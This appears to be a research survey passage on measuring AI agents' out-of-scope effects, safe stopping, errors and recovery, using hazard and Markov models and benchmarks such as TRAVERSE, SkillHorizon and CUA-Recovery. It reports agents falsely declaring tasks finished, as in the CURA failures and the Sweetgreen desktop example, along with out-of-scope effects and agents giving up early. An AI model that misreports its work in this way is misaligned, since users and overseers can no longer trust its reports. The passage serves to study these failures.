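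The cumulative incidence has the same formula as for loops, with attempts in place of days. Bouke uses it to show that the ratio of two hazards does not determine the risk within a budget. Suppose no run stops safely, and completion and an out-of-scope effect each have a hazard of 0.01 per attempt. The probability of an out-of-scope effect within ten attempts is then 0.092 by Bouke's figures (0.0915 before the last rounding). If both hazards are 0.10, the ratio is still 1, but the probability is 0.446.

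Runs in both processes would eventually split evenly between the two endings, but at different speeds. After ten attempts, 82% of runs in the slower process are still going, compared with 11% in the faster one. A 9% rate of out-of-scope effects at ten attempts is therefore little help in estimating the risk at a hundred, unless the evaluation also reports how many runs were still going.

Safe stopping matters more as the attempt budget grows. Adding a safe-stopping hazard of 0.03 to the slower process lowers the risk within ten attempts only from 9% to 8%, but it lowers the eventual risk from 50% to 20%. If the task can't be completed within the allowed scope, only safe stopping or a monitor can end the run before an out-of-scope effect occurs. Without either, even a tiny constant hazard makes such an effect certain if the number of attempts is unlimited.

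If the hazards are constant, the formula also gives the largest budget that keeps the risk below a chosen limit. For a limit of 5% and no safe stopping, the slower process allows five attempts and the faster one allows none. Bouke cautions that this calculation depends on the model and is not a guarantee. An agent that knows its budget may behave differently as it runs out, so hazards measured with a budget of ten may not apply to a budget of fifty.

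Bouke further divides the hazard of an out-of-scope effect into the chance that the agent attempts one and the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. A hazard of 0.01 could come from an agent that tries on 1% of occasions and always succeeds, or from one that tries on 10% of occasions and succeeds in a tenth of its attempts. Blocked attempts don't end the run, so evaluators have to log them separately to tell these agents apart.

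### What 102 evaluations record

Bouke then checked 102 agent-safety evaluations, published between January 2025 and September 2026, for the data that the model needs.

| What the evaluation records | Evaluations (of 102) |
|---|---|
| Out-of-scope effects or violations of the task's specification | 87 |
| Safe stopping as an outcome of its own | 26 |
| Both of these | 20 |
| Exhausted budgets separately from failures | 10 fully, 10 partly, 79 not |
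| Blocked attempts separately from effective ones | 11 fully, 12 partly, 79 not |
| Step-by-step records that others can use | 20 fully, 6 partly |

In the three remaining evaluations, the question about budgets did not apply or Bouke could not answer it. Ninety of the 102 evaluations do not state whether the agent knew its budget. The evaluations also use 17 units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute, so their hazards would not be comparable even if everyone published them.

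None of the evaluations records all the data needed for the model. From the 26 with at least some step-by-step records, Bouke could obtain the hazard of an out-of-scope effect in 11 and the hazard of safe stopping in 3, sometimes only after relabelling the logs. A study with 840 runs was the closest to complete. It separates exhausted budgets from failures and logs blocked attempts, but does not record safe stopping.

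The counts are approximate. The 79 evaluations that Bouke recorded as not distinguishing exhausted budgets from failures include those that did not mention the distinction. A second reader checked a sample of 30 evaluations and agreed with the first on 73% to 77% of the questions about whether an evaluation separates budgets, separates attempts or releases logs. Resolving every unclear answer the other way would raise the 79 to 90, and the 26 that treat safe stopping as its own outcome to 38. Even then, no evaluation with step-by-step records would meet all the requirements. Bouke designed the model and the audit, so an evaluation can fail the audit and still serve its own purpose well.

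### When is an exhausted budget a failure?

As with the renamed account, how to classify an exhausted budget depends on the purpose of the analysis. It counts as a failure if the aim is to measure whether the agent can finish within that budget. If the aim is to estimate how the run would have continued, it counts as censoring, provided the cutoff had nothing to do with how the run was going.

In some benchmarks, running out of steps or budget is the failure the designers want to detect. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tests whether agents in simulated environments recognise that a task is finished. The agent must end the run itself by reporting the result, so an agent that reaches the step limit without a report has failed at what the benchmark measures. *BAGEN* (2026) examines whether agents can predict that they will run out of budget, and counts a run as failed if it uses up the budget without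 solving the task. In a box-pushing puzzle, models still rated more than 70% of these failed runs as feasible when the runs had used 60% of the budget.

An evaluator can also measure success at several time limits. *CheckerBench* (2026) applies limits of 10 to 50 minutes to existing runs, counts unfinished runs as unsuccessful at each limit, and keeps all 300 tasks in the denominator. This gives the cumulative incidence of success by each limit and needs no censoring. The agents never faced a real ten-minute deadline, so the results can't show how they would behave under one.

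The treatment of exhausted budgets matters most when they make up a large share of failures. In *DetourBench* (2026), 95 of 99 failures were runs that used up their budget, which was one and a half times the length of the shortest solution. Censoring those runs would leave only four failures. By contrast, *CURA* (2026) reports that 64 of 71 failures by a strong agent that operates computer programs ended with the agent declaring the task complete, and only six with an exhausted budget. A much smaller model reached the limit of 100 steps in 147 runs, but the benchmark still scored 15 of those as correct.

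Giving agents more time can show how attempts cut off by the time limit would have ended. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents that work on a command line. More than half of all failed attempts had run out of time, and the share ranged from 18% to 68% depending on the harness. At the standard time limit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with one harness than with another. Most of that gap disappeared when the agents had up to 32 times as long, so the slower harness had mainly needed more time. For most agents, few timeouts remained at the longest limit, but some tasks were still unsolved.

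Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, took 87 runs that had reached their limit of seven steps in HotpotQA, a test of answering questions by searching for several facts. They continued each run about nine times from where it had stopped. On average, 24% of the continuations succeeded. About two thirds of the runs succeeded in none of their continuations, and 23% succeeded in more than half.

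This affects the overall success rate. Of the 2,000 original runs, 1,529 had finished, and 58% of those succeeded. Counting the unfinished runs as failures gives a rate of 45%. If the resumed runs were typical of the 458 that reached the limit, adding the expected successes from those 458 gives about 50%. Dropping unfinished runs therefore overstated the agent's ability, and counting them as failures understated what it could do with more steps.

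Censoring assumes that runs cut off at a given point resemble the runs still under observation there, not that unfinished runs would do as well as finished ones. When every run has the same step limit, the limit removes all the remaining runs at once, so it can't distort the estimates up to that step. The estimates don't cover later steps, which is why Raghu and colleagues had to resume the runs. Bogdanov and colleagues censored agents that had not claimed the small reward by step 20, which is safe as long as nobody extends the curve beyond that step.

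A fixed limit can still cause informative censoring if it uses a different clock from the analysis. Suppose an operator gives every run the same budget for model calls, and an analyst measures hazards per step. Agents that struggle may write longer answers and run out of money after fewer steps. The estimated hazard of failure is then too low, just as it is when an operator shuts down runs that look stuck.

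Some technical stops also depend on how well the agent is doing. Raghu and colleagues report that of 500 runs in WebShop, a simulated online shop, 163 finished, 145 reached the limit of 30 steps and 192 stopped because the agent's output was malformed. They censored the 145 but excluded the 192, since malformed output may mean the agent was struggling. A competing-risks analysis could keep all 500 runs by treating malformed output as a separate ending. This seems better for studying what happens to a typical run, because the exclusion removes 38% of the data and probably many of the worst runs.

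Labels from existing failure studies often can't be used as the endings in a competing-risks model, because those endings must be mutually exclusive. *UniACE* (2026) allows several labels for one failed run, such as a timeout and a reasoning error, and *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes such combinations as common. An analyst would have to record the timeout as the ending and the reasoning error as a possible cause.

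### Breakdowns that an agent can leave

So far, the operator has shut down every looping run. Suppose instead that the operator waits, and that a looping agent has a 25% chance each day of leaving the loop. For simplicity, the agent can't go bankrupt while looping. The other hazards stay the same.

| | First breakdown by day 60 | Actual state on day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | 38% | 1.5% |
| Bankruptcy | 57% | 81% |
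| No breakdown yet / operating | 5% | 17% |

Both columns are correct, but a competing-risks model estimates only the first. It covers each run only up to the first loop, so it leaves out the agent's return to work, any later loops and any later bankruptcy. Most of the runs in the 38% recover and then go bankrupt, so someone who read that figure as the share of runs permanently stopped by loops would work on the wrong problem. A multistate model is therefore needed when agents can recover from loops.

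An analyst can still use a competing-risks model if only *endless* loops count as an ending, but has to date them without hindsight. If a loop counts as endless after ten days, the event happens on the tenth day of the loop. Dating it back to the first day would use information that nobody had at the time. It would also miss a loop that began on day 55 of a study that ends on day 60, because the study would end before the loop had lasted ten days.

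Bouke's model has the same limitation. An out-of-scope effect ends the run in the model, but in one incident report Bouke reviewed, the agent stopped by itself after such an effect. Bouke suggests a multistate extension for these cases. Bouke's proposed log format already has a field for what follows the effect, including recovery, but evaluators would fill it in only once per run, so the log could not record a second error after that recovery.

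## Can errors and recoveries be read reliably from an agent's logs?

To estimate how often an agent recovers, an analyst needs every step of its runs labeled as sound, in error or failed for good. Logs record the agent's messages, its tool calls and the results, but not these labels, so the analyst has to get them from human annotators, from language models acting as judges, or from an algorithm that clusters similar steps.

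### From clusters to a Markov chain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses a clustering method called TraceToChain, which first describes each step by numerical features. These can come from simple rules that record the type of tool, whether the step was a retry and any error code, or from a language model that encodes the agent's written reasoning.

TraceToChain then applies Ward clustering, which starts with each step in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that add the least within-cluster variation when combined. It chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score, which measures how much closer steps are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. Each cluster becomes a state of the chain, which also has two absorbing states for success and failure.

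Next, it counts the moves between states. With *m* clusters, the estimated probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* is

(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (cᵢ + m + 2),

where cᵢⱼ is the number of observed moves from *i* to *j* and cᵢ is the number of all moves out of *i*. The extra 1, known as Laplace smoothing, prevents a probability of zero for moves that happen not to appear in the logs. With few data, it can also create much of the estimated risk. Suppose there are five clusters and the logs show 20 moves out of one of them, none to failure. The estimated chance of failure from that state is still 1/27 per step, which adds up to 53% over 20 steps.

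The fitted chain must pass two tests. The first compares it with a chain that also uses the previous state, and the fitted chain passes if it has the lower Akaike information criterion. This is 2*k* − 2ℓ, where *k* is the number of parameters and ℓ is the log-likelihood. The second is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of how long successful runs take, which the chain fails if the observed and predicted distributions differ too much.

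Both tests are necessary. When the developers simulated 15 sets of runs in which the previous state mattered, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test accepted the simple chain in all 15, while the Akaike criterion rejected it in all 15. A chain can therefore correctly predict when runs will succeed and still be wrong about what follows an error.

TraceToChain reports uncertainty with a Bayesian interval for each probability, computed from the smoothed counts, and with a bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on runs drawn at random, with replacement, from the original set. In one example, based on public summaries of agent failures, the chance of moving from "retry" straight to success was 3.4%, with an interval from 0.4% to 9.2%. Such intervals normally treat the clusters as fixed, and they were wider when the bootstrap also repeated the clustering.

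The developers simulated 400 runs for each of seven agent frameworks, fitted a Markov chain to half of each set and tested its predictions on the other half. The predicted share of runs that had succeeded by a given step differed from the actual share by at most 0.053, a gap that chance alone could produce with 200 test runs. But the simulated runs were themselves generated by a Markov chain and had features that made the states easy to tell apart, so the result shows only that the method can find such a chain where one exists. The developers left testing on raw logs for later work, including logs from SWE-bench, where agents fix reported bugs in real software, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

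Even a chain that fitted real logs perfectly might not measure recovery, because its states are activities, such as planning, calling a tool, retrying and waiting, which don't show whether the agent has made an error. An agent can be right to retry after a network timeout, or can write a tidy plan based on a false belief. The agent that waited 81 turns for Alex Turner would be in the same "wait" state as an agent that had written to the right person.

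Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built state machines from real logs in twelve public datasets, with one state per type of action. A single machine could replay the customer-service runs of four language models without a mismatch, which suggests that the tools and the harness largely determine which actions can follow each other. Statistics based on such states predicted failure well in some datasets. But a move from "edit" to "test" does not by itself show that the agent recovered from an error, and someone still has to judge whether the edit was right.

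### How well do people and model judges find errors?

The largest test of such judgements is TRAVERSE, the benchmark in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. It contains 1,423 runs from software engineering, command-line computer use and bioinformatics. A step counts as an error if the agent commits to a decision that is wrong given the evidence available at that point and leads away from any solution, so merely reading a file can't be an error.

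Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third resolved disagreements. Agreement between the first two, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. Kappa is 0 if two annotators agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. If both find mistakes in half the runs, a kappa of 0.77 means that they give the same answer for almost nine runs in ten. For at least some of the runs, the annotators saw suggestions from a language model, which may have raised their agreement.

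Model judges did much worse. The best judge in each area located the first mistake exactly in 26.8% of flawed software runs and 32.3% of flawed computer-use runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of it in about half of these runs in each area. The table shows three of the six judges. Its last column is calculated from the precision and recall that Rahman and colleagues published.

| Judge | First mistake located, software | First mistake located, computer use | Flawed software runs flagged | Correct software runs flagged |
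|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 71% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 82% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 32% | 17% |

Rahman and colleagues consider it much easier to detect that a run is flawed than to locate the mistake. Their evidence is the judges' F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reached 70% for software and 88% for computer use. But a judge that flagged every run would score 68% and 86%, so the judges did very little to distinguish flawed runs from sound ones.

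Errors are hard to locate even in short logs. *CatchBench* (2026) tested eleven models on 126 failed runs of multi-agent systems, which averaged nine steps. Eight of the models each identified the decisive step, as judged by human annotators, in 33% to 45% of runs.

The problem persists with newer models. Shen and colleagues gave TRAVERSE's instructions to GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and each flagged a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, while a human annotator flagged a mistake in one. Some of the flagged mistakes may have been real errors that the agent repaired, but the instructions exclude these because they define an error as something that contributes to a wrong outcome. A judge that followed the instructions strictly would therefore leave out the repaired errors needed to study recovery.

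Shen and colleagues also compared the labels with the chances of success they had measured by continuing runs from various steps. For 66% of the labels from four judges, the measured chance of success did not fall at the labelled step. Those labels could still be correct, because an error lowers the chance of success only a little when the agent usually recovers. In the earlier three-state example, an error lowered it only from 80% to 67%. With 16 continuations on each side of the step, the typical minimum in the study, measurements would miss a fall of that size about a quarter of the time. The labels may therefore mark real but minor errors, but they are a poor guide to where a run became likely to fail.

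Asking a judge several times does not reliably correct its mistakes. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer in all three attempts for 19 of 20 runs, so its mistakes would not average out. Adding a closely related model would not help much either, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed exactly on 52 of 57 runs. Among the other pairs, GPT-5.5 and OpenAI o3 agreed most often, but on only 21 runs.

Continuing the agent from each point in a run requires no judges, but it took an average of 331 continuations per failed run. It also requires reconstructing the computer's state exactly, which worked for about three quarters of the runs. Even when reconstruction works, the method is better at showing that a run is lost than at finding the step responsible. In simulated repetitions, it identified the exact step with the largest fall in the chance of success only 28% of the time.

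### What labelling mistakes do to the recovery rate

Because errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make a large share of a judge's flags wrong. In the data that Rahman and colleagues used to train their own judge, annotators had marked 9% of steps as incorrect. If a judge caught all of these but also flagged 5% of the correct steps, about a third of its flags would be wrong.

The false-alarm rate also varies widely between automatic judges. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested several on 100 clean runs. A model with 14 billion parameters that checked every step raised no false alarms, while one with 8 billion flagged all 100 runs.

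Suppose an agent's logs contain 1,000 sound steps and 30 error episodes of ten steps each, all of which end in recovery. The estimate of *r* is the number of recoveries divided by the number of steps in error, or 30/300 = 0.10. If a judge wrongly flags 20 isolated sound steps as errors, each looks like an error that the agent corrected one step later, and the estimate rises to 50/320 ≈ 0.16.

| Labels | Recoveries | Steps in error | Estimated *r* | Estimated *q* |
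|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 30 | 300 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 20 false alarms of one step each | 50 | 320 | 0.16 | 0.051 |
| One step in the middle of each episode labelled sound | 60 | 270 | 0.22 | 0.058 |
| Each error dated three steps late | 30 | 210 | 0.14 | 0.028 |

The false alarms raise the share of steps in error only from 23% to 25%, but they make the agent seem to err much more often and recover much faster. If ten more episodes had ended in terminal failure, the false alarms would also raise the share of errors followed by recovery from 75% to 83%.

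Missed error steps can distort the estimate of *r* even more. If a judge misses one step in the middle of each error episode, it splits every episode in two and adds a recovery that never happened. The estimate then more than doubles, even though 90% of the error steps are labelled correctly.

Deleting all one-step errors would not be safe. If the 20 flagged steps were real errors that the agent corrected at once, 0.16 would be the right answer and 0.10 would be too low.

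### Hidden Markov models

The standard way to account for labeling errors is a hidden Markov model, which treats the true state as unobserved and the label as an imperfect signal of it. The model includes the probabilities of moving between true states and the probability of each label in each true state.

For example, let *q* be 0.03 and *r* 0.10, with no terminal failures. The judge flags 2% of sound steps and 90% of steps in error. If it flags a single step between two that are known to be sound, there are two explanations:

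false alarm: 0.97 × 0.02 × 0.97 = 0.0188

one-step error: 0.03 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.0027

If the judge flags a single step, a false alarm is seven times as likely as a real error. But if it flags two steps in a row, a two-step error is six times as likely as two false alarms. The model can therefore give isolated flags less weight without ignoring them.

In practice, the neighbouring states are also uncertain, and the analyst doesn't know the probabilities in advance. The usual algorithm starts with a guess at the probabilities and uses all the labels in the run to calculate how likely each state is at each step. It then re-estimates the probabilities, weighting each possible state by how likely it is, and repeats both calculations until the results barely change.

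The model assumes that the true states form a Markov chain. If the agent corrects most errors immediately and rarely corrects the rest, a model with one error state may misclassify the quickly corrected errors as false alarms. A second error state for old errors, or a hidden semi-Markov model, would help.

It also assumes that the label at each step depends only on the true state at that step. This is doubtful for a judge that reads a whole run. If the judge misunderstands the task, it may flag ten correct steps in a row for the same reason, and the model will count them as a real episode. Telling the judge how the run ended could have a similar effect, since it may look for mistakes throughout a failed run.

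Finally, the algorithm finds states that statistically explain the labels or features, and these may not correspond to "sound" and "in error". Given only tool calls, it might separate reading from editing instead. Cho and colleagues regard the hidden states of such models as uninterpretable for this reason. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends hidden Markov models as a next step for logs that fail its tests, but it does not fit one.

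Human labels for a random sample of steps would make the model more trustworthy. The analyst could use them to estimate the judge's error rates and hold those rates constant in the model, leaving the algorithm to estimate only the transitions between states. The sample must include steps the judge did not flag, because otherwise the analyst cannot tell what the judge missed.

### When did the error begin?

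An error may go unnoticed for many steps, so its recorded start depends on whether the annotator marks the cause or the first visible sign. *Failure as a Process* recorded both for 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. A language model drafted the labels and two people finalised them, with a kappa between 0.78 and 0.94 for the main labels. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the point after which the run did not recover, and about 16 for the first visible sign of the error.

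An analyst who times each error from its first visible sign would begin many episodes after the agent had lost its chance to recover. Those episodes would seem unrecoverable from the start, even though the agent had several earlier steps in which it could have corrected the error.

Earlier causes are harder to agree on. For 88 failed runs, Wang and colleagues compared what their model annotator labelled as the origin of the error with the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. The two matched in 40 runs. The model's label was earlier in 37, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the false assumption that the agent later acted on.

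Agents sometimes recover from an error without any sign of noticing it, so the moment of recognition can't be used to date the error's start. Duan and colleagues dated the start, recognition and recovery of each error separately, and found no visible recognition in 172 of 725 recoveries. In their example, an agent keeps switching between two product pages without learning anything new, then picks the right product and moves on. An analyst who required an explicit admission of error would miss almost a quarter of the recoveries.

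Late detection can bias the estimated recovery rate in either direction. Dating every error three steps late raises the estimate of *r* from 0.10 to 0.14 in the example above, because the episodes look shorter. But unnoticed errors are probably often brief, and leaving them out lowers the estimate.

Some failures have no identifiable start. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs, of which 588 failed without a single decisive mistake. Such failures made up about 43% of all failed runs and 50% of those in software engineering. They call these failures diffuse and describe them as building up gradually, though annotators may have overlooked a mistake in some of them. The gradual losses that Shen and colleagues measured suggest that many of these failures did build up gradually.

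A three-state model does not fit failed runs that get worse without a clear error. Leaving them out restricts the results to failures with a clear turning point. Labelling them as sound until the end records them as direct moves from sound to failed, which makes it look as if the agent had no chance to recover. An analyst could add a "doubtful" state for these runs, but annotators would probably find it harder to agree on than a first mistake. A study should at least report how many failed runs it could not label.

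### Why failed runs are not enough

Many studies annotate only failed runs, since those seem the most informative about errors. Recovery rates estimated from these runs are biased even if every label is correct, because recovering from an error makes a run more likely to succeed and therefore be excluded from the sample.

The three-state chain with success shows the size of the effect. With *q* = 0.03, *r* = 0.25, *b* = 0.05 and *g* = 0.02, the agent recovers from five errors in six. On average, 100 runs look like this:

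| | Runs | Errors with recovery | Fatal errors | Share with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Successful runs | 80 | 80 | 0 | 100% |
| All runs | 100 | 100 | 20 | 83% |

The bias also depends on task length. If tasks are shorter, so that a sound run finishes with probability 0.10 at each step instead of 0.02, the agent still recovers from 83% of its errors overall. But the share it recovers from in failed runs drops to 19%, because there is less time for other errors before the fatal one. Comparing only failed runs could therefore make an agent seem better at recovering on long tasks when its ability is the same.

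Duan and colleagues' data show the same pattern. On average, agents recovered from 71.9% of the errors in a successful run and 37.8% of those in an unsuccessful one. The figure for successful runs is below 100% partly because a run can pass its test with an error still in place.

Recording only one main error per failed run, as Wang and colleagues did, makes the problem worse. In 11 of the 88 runs, the failure originated later than the step that human annotators had marked. In most of these runs, the annotators had marked a real error that the agents later repaired, and a different error caused the failure. A study of recovery would need to count both errors.

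Annotating every successful run may be impractical, but a random sample is enough. In the example, an analyst could label all 20 failed runs and a random 20 of the 80 successful ones, then count each labeled successful run four times. On average, this gives 100 recoveries and 20 fatal errors, as in the full data.

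## How often do AI agents recover from their mistakes?

Published recovery rates for AI agents range from zero to almost 90%. Much of the difference comes from how researchers define recovery, and much of the rest from how easily the agent can tell that something has gone wrong.

### Runs that succeed after a first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, the study behind the TRAVERSE benchmark, covers both successful and failed runs, so its recovery rate avoids the bias of looking only at failures. Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 runs: 1,851 in a command-line terminal, which they call computer use, 565 in software engineering and 102 in bioinformatics. The first two groups came from existing datasets, whose agents used four harnesses and 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The study counts an agent as having recovered if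 it makes at least one mistake and still solves the task.

Agents solved the task in 30.5% of the 1,122 runs in which they made at least one mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. The overall rate is closer to 19% because most of the runs come from computer use; an even mix would give about 45%. Rahman and colleagues call the recovery results and the comparison between areas "directional" because they rest on smaller samples than the study's other findings.

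Annotators found no first mistake in the other 1,396 runs, and 808 of these (58%) succeeded. Runs with a first mistake succeeded about half as often.

The recovery rate of 30.5% leaves out the other 588 of those runs, which are the failures described earlier that had no single decisive mistake. If they count as runs with unrepaired errors, the rate falls to 20%. In software engineering, it falls from 72% to 56%.

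The final result is also an imperfect measure of whether an agent recovered from its first mistake, because an agent can repair an error and still fail the task, or complete the task without repairing the error. Small slips may not be counted, because a step counts as an error only if it leads away from any solution. Agents probably correct most small slips, so leaving them out lowers the measured recovery rate.

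Rahman and colleagues used model judges to study what agents did after their first mistake. The agent never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5% of runs and carried on without correcting it in 72.6%. In 13.7% of runs, the agent neither acknowledged nor corrected the mistake and also failed to solve the task. If these three outcomes were unrelated, they would occur together in about 19% of runs. The actual figure is lower partly because software agents overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases and still solved most of their tasks, whereas computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake and failed anyway.

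### Short bursts of wrong steps

Step-by-step labels for the software and computer-use runs show that agents were much more likely to make an error after a wrong step than after a correct one. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step, compared with 3.0% after a correct one. In computer use, the rates were 58.1% and 5.3%.

These numbers define a Markov chain with two states, "correct step" and "wrong step". Let *q* be the chance of a wrong step after a correct one and *p* the chance of a wrong step after a wrong one. A burst of wrong steps then lasts 1/(1 − *p*) steps on average, and the long-run share of wrong steps is

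q / (q + 1 − p).

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step (*q*) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step (*p*) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average burst of wrong steps | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Average stretch of correct steps | 33 steps | 19 steps |
| Share of all steps that are wrong | 5% | 11% |
| Failed runs that end on a correct step | 71% | 88% |
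| Runs with a first mistake that solve the task | 72% | 19% |

The average lengths and the share of wrong steps follow from the chain. The other rows are measurements by Rahman and colleagues.

They interpret the jump from 3.0% to 40.4% as a sign that errors spread from one step to the next. But the figures pool all runs, so a few runs with many errors could produce the same jump. Suppose errors never affected the next step, but one run in twenty had errors in 62% of its steps and the rest had errors in 1.8%. A step would then be wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 41% of the time after a wrong one, almost exactly as observed in software engineering.

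Better evidence that errors spread comes from a model judge that classified each mistake as fresh or as a consequence of an earlier one. Fresh mistakes fell from 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. The classification is difficult, though, and a second model judge agreed with the first only moderately (kappa = 0.64).

### Correct steps in a lost run

In computer use, a run of wrong steps lasted 2.4 steps on average, yet agents solved only 19% of the tasks in which they made a mistake. Each step was labeled on its own, based on the evidence the agent had at that point, so an agent could return to correct steps and still fail the task.

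Suppose an agent misreads its instructions and deletes half the rows of a data file. It then averages the remaining rows, formats the report properly and saves it in the right folder. The burst of errors lasted only one step, but the average in the report is still wrong.

The last steps of failed runs fit this explanation. In computer use, 88% of failed runs ended on a correct step. This is close to the chain's estimate that 89% of all steps are correct, so seeing only the last step would barely help an observer identify a failed run. In software engineering, 71% of failed runs ended on a correct step, although 95% of all steps were correct. The unusually high share of errors at the end of these runs fits Rahman and colleagues' observation that late mistakes often involve checking the work or declaring it finished.

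A shortage of steps is unlikely to explain the low recovery rate in computer use. Among the failed runs in the published benchmark, the median computer-use run had 24 steps, and the median first mistake came at step 7. In software engineering, the medians were 23 steps and step 14. Computer-use agents typically had more steps left after the mistake but recovered much less often.

Fitting the earlier three-state model to these labels would therefore give a misleading recovery probability *r*, about 0.60 per step in software engineering and 0.42 in computer use. The model needs another state for runs in which the agent is taking correct steps but an earlier error is still in place.

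A rough calculation suggests that about 56% of bursts of wrong steps in computer-use runs do lasting damage. By the chain's figures, a run of average length that contains any wrong steps has about two bursts. If each burst has the same chance of doing lasting damage, and nothing else makes these runs fail, a success rate of 19% means that each burst has about a 44% chance of doing no lasting damage, since 0.44 × 0.44 is about 0.19.

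### Errors that the agent goes back and corrects

A more direct approach is to ask whether the agent ever corrected the error itself. Li and Cai (2026) did this in *ReflectPO* for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, before training it to recover better. The model worked on BFCL-v3, which tests function calls over several turns, and on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. GPT-5.6 Terra, the judge, marked every step that contained an explicit error and decided whether the agent later recovered from it.

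| | BFCL-v3 | τ²-bench | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79.38% | 96.04% | 83.68% |
| Steps with an error | 16.27% | 28.74% | 19.49% |
| Erroneous steps that the agent recovered from | 19.18% | 17.48% | 18.74% |
| Runs with errors in which the agent corrected all of them | 17.95% | 3.37% | 14.19% |

Qwen3-8B eventually recovered from fewer than one in five of its erroneous steps, whereas the agents in TRAVERSE took a correct step immediately after a wrong one about half the time. The models, tasks and definitions of recovery all differ. Taking a correct next step is much easier than going back to repair the previous one.

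The rate per step was nearly the same in the two tests, but the share of runs with every error corrected was five times as high in BFCL-v3. A difference in the number of errors per run could explain this. If an agent has a 17.5% chance of correcting each error, independently of the others, it corrects both errors in a two-error run only 3% of the time. The share of fully corrected runs therefore tends to fall as tasks get longer, even if the agent is just as good at correcting each error.

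The judge's own mistakes probably make both rates too low. If it wrongly flags a correct step, the agent has nothing to correct, so the judge will usually record an error without recovery.

### When the environment reports the failure

Agents did much better in a study where the environment checked their work and reported what was wrong. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 1,050 tasks in seven simulated business environments, including finance, logistics and manufacturing. Each task has many goals that depend on one another. If a planned repair has no qualified crew, for instance, the environment can reject the plan and give the reason.

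Liu and colleagues measured the size of a task by the number of tokens in the tool calls and results of a scripted solution. Sizes ranged from 64,000 tokens (64K) to about a million (1M). They counted a recovery when a goal failed a check and passed a later one.

| Outcome for goals that failed a check | 64K tasks | 1M tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Passed within three further checks | 84.4% | 69.6% |
| Passed within seven further checks | 87.9% | 73.0% |
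| Passed at any later check | 88.7% | 74.1% |
| Failed every later check | 5.8% | 15.8% |
| Had no later check | 5.4% | 10.1% |

Recovery within seven checks fell for all five models as tasks grew, by 8.4 percentage points for Grok 4.6 and by 22.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The seven-check limit explains little of this decline. In the largest tasks, only 2.3% of failed goals went through seven further checks without passing, while 24.7% never passed and had fewer than seven because the agent turned to other work or the run ended.

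The average recovery rate fell from 88% in the smallest tasks to 73% in the largest, and larger tasks also produced more failures to recover from. Among runs with at least one such failure, the average number of failed goals was 2.9 in the smallest tasks and 19.8 in the largest. At these recovery rates, about 0.3 goals per run would remain unrepaired in the smallest tasks and about five in the largest.

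The recovery rate also leaves out goals that the agent never attempted. Across all runs, the average share of goals completed fell from 90.4% to 46.8% as tasks grew. Agents often gave up early. In the largest tasks, 54.0% of failed final answers came from runs that had met less than a quarter of their goals and had more than half of their tool calls left.

Liu and colleagues also calculated how many runs would have succeeded if they had been stopped sooner. They included only runs that failed a check within the number of tool calls that the scripted solution needed. In the smallest tasks, 13.6% of these runs had succeeded by that point, and 70.8% had succeeded by the end of the extra allowance, which was half the number of business operations in the scripted solution. In the largest tasks, success rose from 5.3% to 27.4%. The tighter limit would have excluded most of the successful recoveries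 in both groups.

### Hidden errors on a desktop

In desktop work, an error may not become apparent until the end of the run. Hu and colleagues give the example of a user who asked for their usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. The agent, running on Kimi-K3, failed to open the order history at step 3 and built on that mistake. The error became apparent only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

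That delay was longer than most. The median delay between the mistake and its first clear sign was 17 steps across 619 failures of six agents. In 60% of the failures whose error became apparent during the run, the first sign appeared at the last step.

In Hu and colleagues' CUA-Recovery test, agents resume their own failed runs without being warned that anything is wrong. The test has 2,250 starting points across 100 tasks. Human experts first repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, so each starting point contains exactly one error. The agent then has up to 100 more steps.

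| Agent's model | Recovery rate across starting points | Runs in which the agent recognised a problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 18.9–25.5% | 16–32% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.4–23.1% | 8–19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0–7.7% | 19–44% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 2.3–6.4% | 22–33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0–1.2% | 14–26% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 0–0.9% | 14–26% |

These rates are low even though an agent needed to complete the whole task in only one of three attempts. Partial success was more common. GPT 5.5 met between 55% and 69% of the weighted task requirements on average, so many of its runs failed with most of the work done. When Claude Opus 4.8 resumed five steps after the mistake, it recognised that something had gone wrong in 44% of runs but completed none of the tasks.

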